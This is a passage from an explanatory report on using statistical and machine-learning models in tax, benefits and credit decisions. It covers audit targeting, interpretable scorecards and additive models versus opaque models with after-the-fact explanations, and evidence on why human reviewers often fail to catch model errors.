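The property formulas were fitted to thousands of known property values, but the audit score had no comparable data. A tax office finds out whether a firm has evaded tax only by auditing it, and Knebelmann and colleagues note that the audit researchers could not observe evasion beforehand or use it to calibrate their formula. The score was transparent, but it was closer to a checklist of internationally recommended warning signs than to a formula with weights fitted to evasion in Senegal.

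Fitting the formula better might not have been enough. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have detected only moderately more evasion. They consider the results consistent with the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Any such model would also have been trained only on firms that someone had chosen to audit.

The officials also differed in expertise. The people who valued property in Dakar were temporary employees with four days of training. Nearly all had some higher education, but it had not taught them about property rents. The people who selected audits were highly skilled tax officials. An inspector may know things that tax returns do not show, for instance that a restaurant declaring few customers is full every evening.

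Tax evaders also hide what the inspector is looking for. A firm that understates its sales falsifies the records that an accurate score depends on, whereas a building's location and size, which together explain most of its value, are visible from space.

All of these differences occur together in the two experiments, so we cannot tell how much each one matters. The Dakar formula extended the judgment of a few licensed assessors to the whole city, so its success does not count against human expertise. It was more accurate than a few hundred non-experts. The assessors themselves would easily have been more accurate than the formula, since the researchers used their valuations as the truth, but Senegal could not afford to send them to every property.

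A tax office can collect better data for a formula by auditing some taxpayers at random. Pakistan did this in some years, and Lacoste and Farooq (2025) use the data from those years in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* to design a way of choosing whom to audit. For each taxpayer, they estimate how much an audit would recover now, how it would change the tax that person pays in later years, and what it would cost. A taxpayer with modest arrears may be worth auditing if the audit leads to years of honest returns. Random audits make these estimates possible because chance decides who is audited, so the audited and unaudited groups are otherwise similar. The drawback is that some honest people are audited only to collect data.

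A model must also be trained on the right outcomes. According to the IGC, a model in one Indian state could accurately identify ghost firms, which exist only on paper, but inspections based on its results did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model had learned from proxies for wrongdoing that only partly matched what officials could legally act on.

### Mixtures in other settings

An Italian study suggests a smaller role for the model in audit selection. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, uses the tax returns and past audits of Italy's sole proprietors. It estimates that if inspectors still chose 90% of audits, but the model replaced the least promising 10% with the same number of others, detected evasion would rise by as much as 38%.

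That is a large gain from a small change. If the tax office carries out 1,000 audits, the 100 replacements would have to find, on average, nearly four times as much as the average audit does now. A few large evaders could make this possible, but the result is calculated from past records, and the Italian inspectors did not receive the model's list. The Senegalese experience is a reason to expect a smaller gain in practice.

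Field experiments in private lending have also produced mixed results. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, gave some lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit assessment, and those lenders did better than lenders without it. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human with automated approval of car loans and found that the automated loans earned more and defaulted less. Lenders measure success by profits and repayments, so neither result transfers directly to a benefits office.

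*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do worse than that on tasks that involved making a decision, and did better at creating content. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

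One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, while weaker ones override it in the wrong places or trust it too much (automation bias). The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and models have improved a great deal since then. AI is now likely to outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person tended to make decisions worse in such cases.

### When a mixture beats its better half

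Most mixtures of officials' judgment and a formula decide better than the weaker of the two would alone. Outperforming the stronger one is a harder test, and it matters because the office could have used that one by itself.

An office can combine an official's estimate of a case with a model's. Suppose that the model's estimates are typically off by 10,000 and the official's by 15,000, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The average of the two estimates is typically off by about 9,000, which is better than either alone, because the errors partly cancel. If the official is typically off by 25,000, the average is off by about 13,500, which is worse than the model's estimate alone. Giving the official's estimate a weight of only 14% would still improve slightly on the model, with a typical error of about 9,300.

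Errors that the two share do not cancel. The official's estimate deserves some weight only if

correlation of the errors < model's typical error ÷ official's typical error

where a correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. With typical errors of 10,000 and 25,000, the limit is 0.4. An official who reads the same file as the model, and reasons from it in much the same way, may well exceed this. The calculation also assumes that the official's errors do not lean one way. In Dakar they did, and averaging in the officials' valuations would have pulled the expensive buildings back down.

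The office can instead divide the cases between the official and the model. If 200 of its 1,000 claims come from self-employed people, and the official is better at those while the model is better at the rest, the official can decide the 200 and the model the other 800.

| Who decides | Errors on 200 self-employed claims | Errors on 800 other claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 48 | 32 | 80 |
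| Official alone | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Official takes the self-employed, model the rest | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Half of each group to each, by lot | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Dividing the claims by type produces fewer errors than using the model alone, even though the official makes 50% more errors than the model overall. Dividing the same claims at random produces more errors than using the model alone. The gain comes from knowing in advance whether the official or the model should decide each claim. Self-employment is easy to see on a form, but a rule based on "unusual cases" would be much weaker, because somebody first has to notice that a case is unusual.

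The proposal to keep officials for Dakar's cheapest homes divides the work this way, as does the Italian plan to replace only the weakest audits. Both leave most cases to whichever generally performs better, the official or the algorithm, and use the other only where there is a specific reason to expect an improvement. This seems a better starting point than asking an official to review everything a model produces, although it means accepting that the official adds nothing in many cases.

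However the office combines officials and formulas, it has to record the officials' input accurately. The 18 features in Dakar were useful facts, and the officials were standing in front of the building, yet the formula did better without their entries. The office might have done better asking for three features that anyone can recognise. It could also have had assessors recheck a random sample of entries in the first weeks, which would have exposed the trouble with cladding early enough to drop the question.

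A mixed system also needs inspectors to carry out the audits that the model chooses. In Senegal's programme, about 17 more of every 100 audits never took place when a score chose the firms than when inspectors did, and inspectors might treat a small batch of model-chosen audits the same way. A tax office could give those audits to a separate team, or hide whether the model or an inspector chose each firm, as DWP does when it mixes randomly chosen advance requests with flagged ones. Hiding the source, though, means inspectors don't know why a firm is on the list, so they don't know where in its accounts to look.

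## Models that can be read, and explanations of those that cannot

An inspector who knows why a model picked a firm knows which accounts to check first. With an interpretable model, the inspector can read the reason from the calculation, but an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model can be wrong even when the model picked the right firm.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A scorecard gives points for facts about a case, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the invented benefits office uses this card to estimate the chance that a claim is overpaid:

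| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Employer records disagree with the claim | +3 |
| No update from the claimant for 24 months | +1 |
| An earlier review found no error | −2 |

*probability* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*points* − 4)))

Here "exp" raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets, and the formula always gives a result between 0 and 1. A claimant with the first two facts scores 4, which gives 50%. If the employer's record is wrong and the office corrects it, her score drops to 1 and the probability to about 5%. She can work this out by hand. She can also see that sending the overdue update would only lower her score to 3, or 27%, so getting the employer's record corrected would help her more.

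Analysts usually find the points by fitting a logistic regression to past cases:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the case and each *b* is its weight. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so every extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On the card, *b*₀ is −4 and the weights are 3, 1 and −2. In practice, weights are rarely whole numbers, and Rudin (2018) warns in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that rounding them tends to produce inaccurate cards. Newer programs search directly for the best whole-number card, which takes far more computation.

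Lenders also sort inputs such as income into bands before they fit the weights. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) do this in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* and give each band the value ln(share of all good borrowers who fall in the band ÷ share of all defaulters who fall in it). If 60% of good borrowers own their home but only 30% of defaulters do, the value for owning a home is ln(60% ÷ 30%), or about 0.7.

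A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits settles the case. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, which a program built from Florida records to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
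3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

She reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use and that takes more than 130 inputs. The program looks for the list that minimises

*share of past cases misclassified* + λ × *number of rules*

where λ is the accuracy the analyst would give up to have one rule fewer. At λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it gets at least one more case in every hundred right.

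The benefits office could not use this formula unchanged because overpaid claims are so rare there. A rule that flags 100 claims, 30 of them overpaid, corrects 30 errors but creates 70, so the program would return an empty list of rules. To get any rules, the office would have to count a missed overpayment as worse than a false flag. For this rule, it would have to count as at least 2.3 times as bad.

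Additive models give each input a curve in place of a fixed weight:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

The curve for months since the last update might rise for 24 months and then level off, whereas the card has a single step at 24 months. An official can print the curves, read off a value for each input and add the values up. A popular version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, builds its curves through thousands of tiny corrections, taking the inputs in turn. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs, written *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), but these make the model somewhat harder to read.

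Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found an odd pair term when they fitted such a model to loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. The term implied that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. The model as a whole may not have predicted this, because a pair term only corrects the separate curves for salary and loan size, and both curves ran in the expected direction. Still, the researchers could see the oddity and test it. Even nine pair terms improved the model by at most 0.4%, so a lender could leave them all out.

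### Explaining an opaque model

XGBoost, the opaque model in most of the credit studies here, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree can combine several inputs. A person could follow one tree but not hundreds. The three common kinds of explanation are Shapley values, counterfactuals and reason codes.

Shapley values come from game theory and divide a prediction among the inputs. The calculation starts from the average prediction for all cases, reveals the facts of one case in some order, and records how much each fact moves the prediction. It then averages these movements over every possible order. For input *j* out of *d* inputs:

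φ*ⱼ* = sum over all groups *S* without *j* of [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *j*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The last bracket is the change in the prediction when *j* joins the inputs already revealed. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *j*. Three inputs can be ordered in six ways, but 20 can be ordered in more than two quintillion, so the usual program, SHAP, relies on approximations and shortcuts.

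For an additive card the order makes no difference, and the formula reduces to

φ*ⱼ* = *points for this claimant* − *average points for all claimants*

Suppose employer records disagree in 10% of claims, 40% of claimants have sent no update for 24 months, and 20% have passed an earlier review. The average points are then 0.3, 0.4 and −0.4, for an average total of 0.3. The claimant with 4 points gets Shapley values of 2.7 for the employer record, 0.6 for the missing update and 0.4 for the earlier review, which add up to the 3.7 points between her and the average. The last value may puzzle her, since her claim has never been reviewed and the card gives her no points for that. Both figures are correct, because the card counts from zero and the Shapley value from the average claimant. The reduction holds only for points. For probabilities, the order matters again, because going from a score of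 3 to 4 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 0 to 1 adds only 3.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Suppose the office flags claims with 3 points or more. The claimant with 4 points would not have been flagged if the employer's record had agreed with her claim, which would have left her with 1 point, or if an earlier review had found no error, which would have left her with 2. A program that looks for the smallest change in points would pick the review, and that explanation is true but of no use to her. The explanation about the employer's record is better, but it doesn't show which of the two earnings figures is wrong, so a nervous claimant might change her own accurate figure to match the employer's mistake.

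Reason codes are short standard phrases, such as "income does not match records", that lenders put in refusal letters. US credit law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, however complex the model (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*). With a scorecard, the lender can list the items on which the applicant lost the most points. With an opaque model, it can rank the Shapley values and print the phrases for the top few. The phrases don't show how much each item counted, so the applicant can't tell whether fixing the first one would be enough for approval.

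Some institutions now have a language model turn Shapley values, which are themselves an explanation of another model's output, into a plain-English paragraph for staff. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) warn in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that such a paragraph may be plausible without matching the logic of the model it is meant to explain.

### How explanations mislead

Correlated inputs cause trouble for most explanation methods. Suppose the office holds both a payroll record and a tax record for each claimant, and the two have always agreed because the employer files them together. One model assigns 3 points to the payroll record, and another assigns 1.5 to each record. The two models give every past claimant the same score, but their explanations differ, and an unrelated item worth 2 points would be the top reason only in the second model. If a claimant objects and gets the payroll record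 corrected while the tax record stays wrong, she loses 3 points under the first model and 1.5 under the second.

Schwartz and colleagues report that SHAP sometimes spreads importance across a pair of correlated inputs and sometimes gives one a positive value and the other a negative one. They recommend checking for correlations before trusting a list of top inputs. When they dropped the lower-ranked inputs of correlated pairs from their own list, the models lost no accuracy.

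Partial dependence plots, another common method, set one input to the same value in every case, leave the other inputs unchanged, and average the predictions. When inputs are correlated, this creates impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the plot then depends on the model's predictions for them.

Different methods can also give different accounts of the same model. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested this by turning each explanation back into a predictor. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, adding up the effects it reports should reproduce the model's predictions. On 13 real datasets, predictors built from SHAP reproduced 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 70% for partial dependence plots and 54% for LIME, which fits a simple model around each individual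 case. Much of LIME's shortfall came from the scale of its effects, and rescaling them raised its figure to 76%, while SHAP's rose to 82%. The test averages many individual explanations into one curve per input, so it measures how well a method describes the model as a whole. The explanation in a single letter may be more or less accurate than these figures suggest.

Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged some explanations and tested whether common measures of explanation quality detected the damage. Two measures that favor short, concentrated explanations gave the damaged ones higher scores. An office that chooses the method that produces the neatest letters could easily choose a worse method.

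The stability of an explanation is also a weak guide to its accuracy. Tiwari (2026) found in *CredWise* that SHAP ranked the inputs of a loan model almost identically in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. This suggests that the method is consistent, but a consistent method can produce the same wrong ranking in both years.

Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets an explanation of something the model did not do. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and concluded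 that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Someone who fitted a simple model to DWP's referrals of benefit advances could make the same mistake about nationality.

This last problem affects fitted copies more than Shapley values, because SHAP queries the model itself. But SHAP comes in two versions. One fills in the unrevealed inputs at random and gives no credit to an input the model does not use. The other fills them in from similar cases and can credit such an input if it is correlated with one the model uses. Selbæk and Hammer found almost no difference between the versions on their data, but they note that users usually keep the software's default. An office that uses SHAP to explain why it stopped someone's payments should at least know which version it is running.

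### What readability costs in accuracy

The studies measure accuracy mainly by AUC. For a credit model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Data | Scorecard or other linear model | Additive model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans (Schwartz and colleagues) | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
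| Taiwanese credit defaults (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.719 | – | 0.775 |
| East African bank account ownership (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.854 | – | 0.873 |
| 13 mixed datasets (Selbæk and Hammer) | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.917 |

On the Lending Club loans, the additive model, which can be read, came out slightly ahead. But Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, and tuning might have helped XGBoost more than the others. In Taiwan, XGBoost would correctly rank about 78 out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, and the scorecard about 72. This gap of about six points is slightly above the usual range, since Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of many models gained 3 to 5 points. The Taiwanese comparison used a conventional scorecard, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap an additive model would have closed.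 On the 13 mixed datasets, an additive model closed about half of the corresponding gap.

Kanziga and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by adding an opaque correction to a scorecard:

*final probability* = *scorecard probability* + *weight* × *XGBoost's estimate of the scorecard's error*

The opaque model's weight in the mixture is largest where the scorecard is least certain. In Taiwan the mixture was as accurate as XGBoost. The researchers called a prediction fully interpretable when at least 90% of it came from the scorecard, and only 6.3% of Taiwanese borrowers got one. A mixture like this is as accurate as an opaque model partly because it relies on an opaque component for most people's predictions.

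In the East African data, the opaque part also made up a larger share of the predictions for some groups than for others. Predictions that came less than 70% from the scorecard were 18 percentage points more common among rural than urban people, and 32 points more common among people with at most primary schooling than among those with more. Men and women hardly differed. Some of this gap may come from how the share is measured. The model predicts who has a bank account, and rural and less-educated people probably start with lower scorecard probabilities. A correction of 0.05 leaves the scorecard with 92% of the total when its probability is 0.60, but only 67% when it is 0.10. Even so, an office that adopted such a mixture would more often give its weakest explanations to rural and less-educated people, who may find it hardest to challenge them.

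None of these figures translates directly into public money, but an office can estimate the financial effect by running both models on old cases. If an opaque model raised the share of correct flags from 28% to 30%, the invented office would find 100 more overpaid claims in its 5,000 reviews and would spare 100 people with correct claims from review. It can weigh that gain against the errors that officials, advisers and claimants would find if they could read the model.

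### Rudin's case for interpretable models, and the replies

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as income or age, the kind of data that benefits and tax offices hold. Her best evidence is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by 1% at most. The team made larger gains, which comparisons on a fixed dataset miss, when it could read a model's results, notice faults in the data and fix them. Interpretability therefore made the final model more accurate.

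She also argues that officials often know things the data do not include. Suppose an official learns that the claimant with 4 points sent no updates because she was in hospital. With the card, he can remove one point and get 27%, but if he had only an opaque score of 50%, he could not tell how much to subtract.

Clerical errors are also more likely to affect models with many inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three inputs. Dakar's property formula did better without its 18 hand-entered features for much the same reason.

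Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The most direct reply is that readable models are sometimes less accurate, as in Taiwan, and that after-the-fact explanations let an office keep the more accurate one. This dispute is still open. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) lists many negative results about explanations of individual predictions, including a 2022 finding that they do not serve their purpose in many legal contexts, but it treats such explanations as worth improving.

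In Selbæk and Hammer's results, a predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations alone reached an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the opaque models, so the explanations contained most of what the models had learned. But an additive model, which people can read directly, reached 0.900 when fitted to the same data. Since the readable model predicted slightly better than the explanations, the office might as well use it. The opaque models' remaining advantage probably comes from combinations of inputs, which a list of separate contributions leaves out. If so, the explanations are weakest in the cases where the opaque models predict better than the readable one.

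Practitioners also object that readability is only one of their requirements. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as conditions a system must meet before its explanations matter. Cost and speed then limited what was feasible. These interviews are good evidence of how institutions choose, though people who already run opaque systems may overestimate how much accuracy they would lose without them.

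A model can also be interpretable in form but too big to read. Rudin suggests that people can handle only about seven things at once, and the full Lending Club model had 87 inputs. Schwartz and colleagues used an opaque model as a research tool to reduce the number. They trained XGBoost on all the inputs, ranked them with SHAP, and fitted an additive model to the top ten, with little loss of accuracy. An error in the SHAP ranking does less harm here, because it can make the final model less accurate but does not give a claimant a false reason for a decision. Rudin accepts this use of opaque models.

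Her weaker proposal seems the least that public offices should do. They hold the data, and an analyst can make the comparison in a few weeks. An opaque model could still prove more accurate, but the office would have to show what benefit the extra accuracy brings. The office also needs someone whose job is to object when a readable rule is bad, as Robodebt's averaging was.

### A tree, ten neural networks and a human editor

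*Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022) presents an early full design for using all three together. Its data covered 4,445 short-term loans that a UK lender had made to new customers, with 13 facts about each loan or borrower.

The first model was a fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of questions where at least one answer to each question settles the case. Its five questions covered years in the current job, past defaults, savings, housing and type of job. An applicant with at least five years in the job got the loan at once. In the test data, 354 of 404 such applicants repaid.

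Next they trained ten neural networks on the same five facts and plotted how the predicted risk changed with each fact. Where the ten curves lay close together, the researchers could be more confident in the pattern. The plots exposed weaknesses in the tree. Going from no experience to five years cut the predicted risk by only a third, so it was risky to stop at five years without checking further facts. A fixed job hardly changed the predicted risk unless the applicant also had savings.

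The researchers then edited the tree by hand. One revision swapped the questions on housing and type of job. A further revision required applicants with five to ten years in the job to also have a clean record, and those with a fixed job to also have some savings. The researchers limited themselves to one extra branch per question to keep the tree easy to use.

They tested each method on 100 random splits of the data. The table applies the methods' error rates to 1,000 applicants, of whom 710 would repay and 290 would default, the same proportions as in the data.

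| Method | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 290 | 71.0% |
| Original tree | 170 | 106 | 72.6% |
| Tree with two questions swapped | 54 | 184 | 76.6% |
| Tree with added conditions | 70 | 168 | 76.6% |
| Ten neural networks, all 13 facts | 75 | 138 | 78.8% |
| Logistic regression, all 13 facts | 60 | 154 | 79.1% |

The edited trees were four percentage points more accurate than the original tree and about as accurate as XGBoost, at 76.7%. Gadzinski and Castello call the improvement over the original significant, though in their own test it narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level. They also edited the tree after seeing how the original performed on test loans, so the reported accuracy of the edited trees is probably slightly too high.

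Whether the edits improved the tree depends on how much each kind of error costs the lender. Compared with the original, the tree with added conditions refuses 100 fewer good borrowers and approves 62 more defaulters. This benefits the lender only if a default costs less than 1.6 times as much as turning away a good customer. A default on a short-term loan usually costs much more, because the lender risks the whole sum to earn some interest. The original tree was less accurate because the researchers had tuned it to weigh both kinds of error equally. A cautious lender might sensibly have kept it.

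Logistic regression, which is itself interpretable, scored best, but its small lead over the neural networks was well within chance. On these data, a lender would have lost no accuracy by leaving out the neural networks. The only argument for the edited tree is its brevity, which lets a clerk apply it without a calculator. Its accuracy was not significantly below that of the regression. The data included only approved loans, so the results may not hold for applicants whom the lender used to turn away.

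The most useful part of the design for public offices is that people change the rule once, before anyone applies, so every applicant faces the same rule. An official who overrides a model case by case may treat two similar claimants differently without anyone noticing, whereas anyone can question an edit to a published rule. Gadzinski and Castello did not test whether other editors would have read the plots the same way, but an office could easily check this by giving the same plots to two teams.

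### Published criteria and evasion

Agencies often object that people who can read the criteria can evade them. On the invented card, for example, a claimant with 4 points can lower her estimated chance of an overpayment from 50% to 27% by sending an update that reports no change, although her claim is no more accurate than before.

Rudin replies that a system open to this kind of gaming was probably badly designed. If the criteria measure what the office cares about, people who try to score well will do what the office wants, just as someone who pays off debts to improve a credit score becomes a safer borrower. She gives no field evidence for this. Her argument is more convincing for credit than for fraud, because a trader who learns that the tax office checks expenses above 40% of sales can claim 39% without becoming more honest.

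The office can do more by choosing inputs that are hard to manipulate. The employer's record is a good input because a claimant can falsify it only with the employer's help. The missing update is a poor one, and the office could replace it with a change of address that appears in another agency's records but not in the claim. Dakar's remote formula relied on location and built area, which owners cannot easily hide. But an office that used only outside records would miss cash earnings, which appear in nobody's records. Inputs that a cheat cannot change, such as age or neighbourhood, also leave an honest claimant with nothing to correct.

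Zhong and colleagues propose a way to give true reasons for a decision while revealing little of the model, to stop competitors from copying a commercial model by sending it many test applications. If a lender's rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, the lender could tell a 20-year-old that it refused him because his income is below 5,000 and he is 20 or younger. The statement is accurate because everyone who fits that description is refused. In a public office the method would do harm, because the young man would reasonably conclude that he should try again at 21.

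Secrecy is easier to justify for the criteria for choosing whom to check than for the rules that determine what people are owed. People need to know those rules to claim correctly, so there is little reason to hide them. For checks, an office could publish the inputs and error rates but keep the exact threshold secret.

The random reviews that an office needs anyway also help against evasion. If the invented office gave 500 of its 5,000 reviews to unflagged claims, each of those claims would have about a 0.5% chance of being reviewed. That chance is too small to deter many people, but over a few years the office could use the results to see whether overpayments were clustering just below the threshold.

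## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Even if an office uses a readable model, chooses inputs that are hard to fake and reviews some claims at random, most of the people it flags may still have done nothing wrong. When the invented office uses the ranking that is right in 24% of flags, 3,800 of the 5,000 claims that officials open each year are in order. Whether those 3,800 people get a debt letter depends on the officials.

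When these officials get 5% of their reviews wrong, they create 190 wrongful debts. Suppose they instead uphold one false flag in ten. They still catch 90% of the model's false flags, but 380 people now receive a demand for money they don't owe. If the officials also confirm 95% of the real overpayments, the office sends 1,520 debt letters, and a quarter of them are wrong.

Claimants might then be better off without the model. If the office picked its 5,000 claims at random and officials were wrong in 5% of cases, it would wrongly bill about 240 people. With the model, officials review 3,800 correct claims, so they would wrongly bill the same number at an error rate of 6.4%. If flags lead officials to trust the model slightly too much, and this raises their error rate from 5% to more than 6.4%, the model increases the number of wrongful debts, even though it also finds far more real ones.

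### Automation bias and selective reliance

An official who opens a flagged file already has a reason to think something is wrong with it. She may find an unexplained transfer of 300 from the claimant's sister and stop there. If she had picked the same file at random, she might have read on to the letter that explains the transfer. This automation bias can occur without much trust in computers, as long as the official stops looking once she finds something that supports the flag.

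A large experiment on hiring and lending shows how hard it is to determine the effect of human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

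In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic one. They earned more if the applicant they picked had added up more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so participants could see when an applicant's grade was higher because he was a man.

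The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. When they decided alone, they favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet they followed neither model very much. When the overall grades clearly favoured the first applicant in a pair, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them significantly more. The researchers therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But advice that people mostly ignore can still change who gets the job if it pushes a few decisions in every hundred in the same direction. In the invented office, if a flag tipped only five in every hundred of the 3,800 correct claims towards a debt,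 it would account for the whole difference between 190 wrongful debts and 380.

The experiment tested whether people resist discrimination, which is not quite the same as catching errors. The participants also had a financial reason to follow the generic model, which was more accurate in the researchers' checks (92% against 85% in the banking decisions). Benefits officials have no such financial stake in the claimants they assess.

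The experiment also does not show whether explanations reduce over-reliance, because both groups with a model saw them. The researchers produced the grades with LIME. The experiment shows only that displaying a bad reason on the screen did not stop it from influencing people. An office could test whether explanations help by giving half its officials the flag alone and the other half the flag with reasons. It would need about 1,350 false flags in each group to reliably detect a drop from 10% to 7% in the share that officials upheld, so a pilot with a few dozen files would be too small.

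People may also rely on advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI when it supported what they already believed. In two experiments about schoolteachers, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance together with evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

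The absence of automation bias in those experiments does not mean that reviewers catch the model's errors. An official who accepts a machine's wrong flag as readily as a colleague's wrong note will still bill the claimant wrongly.

Selective reliance is also easy to miss in the office's statistics. Suppose that 800 of the 3,800 false flags fall on claimants from a minority that officials distrust. If officials uphold 25% of those flags and 6% of the other 3,000, they produce 200 wrongful debts among the minority and 180 among everyone else. The overall rate is still 10%, so a manager has to break it down by group to see that falsely flagged claimants from the minority are about four times as likely to be wrongly billed as the others.

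### Too many files, and the price of disagreeing

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, has given a more mundane reason why review fails, which is that the people who oversee algorithms have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. He was commenting to the *Financial Times* on Google's email filters, and the Ford School summarises his remarks in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

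The IRS workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). With the same total workload, each remaining employee would have had about a third more work. PYMNTS also reports that revenue agents, who carry out audits, can now have generative AI draft an audit report, which they review and finalise. This saves time, but it means the agent reviews the report instead of writing it.

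Lack of time probably leads reviewers to uphold wrong flags more often than it leads them to dismiss correct ones. The record that raised the flag is already in the file, but somebody usually has to phone an employer or wait for a payslip to get the evidence against it. An official in a hurry will skip that step first.

Officials also have personal reasons to agree with the model. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals after their experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on when to override a model and complained that they got no feedback on how their decisions turned out.

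A small calculation shows how strong this pressure can become. Let *q* be the official's own estimate of the chance that a flagged claim really is overpaid. If she only wants to save herself trouble, she will clear the claim when

*q* × *M* + *w* < (1 − *q*) × *U*

where *M* is the trouble she gets into for clearing a claim that proves to be overpaid, *U* is the trouble she can expect for upholding a flag on a claim that is in order, and *w* is the extra work of writing up an override. If both mistakes cost her ten hours of explaining and overrides need no extra work, she clears any claim that is more likely to be correct than not.

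Now suppose that only one in five wrongly billed claimants objects, so that *U* falls to two hours, and that every override needs a memo that takes an hour. She will clear a claim only if *q* is below about 8%, which means she must be about 92% sure that the claimant is innocent. Nobody told her to apply that standard, and the law may well require the opposite, but the way the office has arranged her work leads her to apply it.

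### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) uses these weaknesses to argue against a popular kind of regulation. He surveyed 40 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies assume people can do this, but the evidence suggests that they cannot. In his view, the requirement also does harm, because it makes a faulty system look respectable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the damage.

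In the invented office, for example, no manager would let the model send out debt letters by itself when 76% of its flags are wrong. But the manager may approve it once an official reviews each flag, without asking how many of the 3,800 false flags the official will uphold. When a wrongful debt comes to light, the vendor can say that its model only made a suggestion, and the manager can blame the official.

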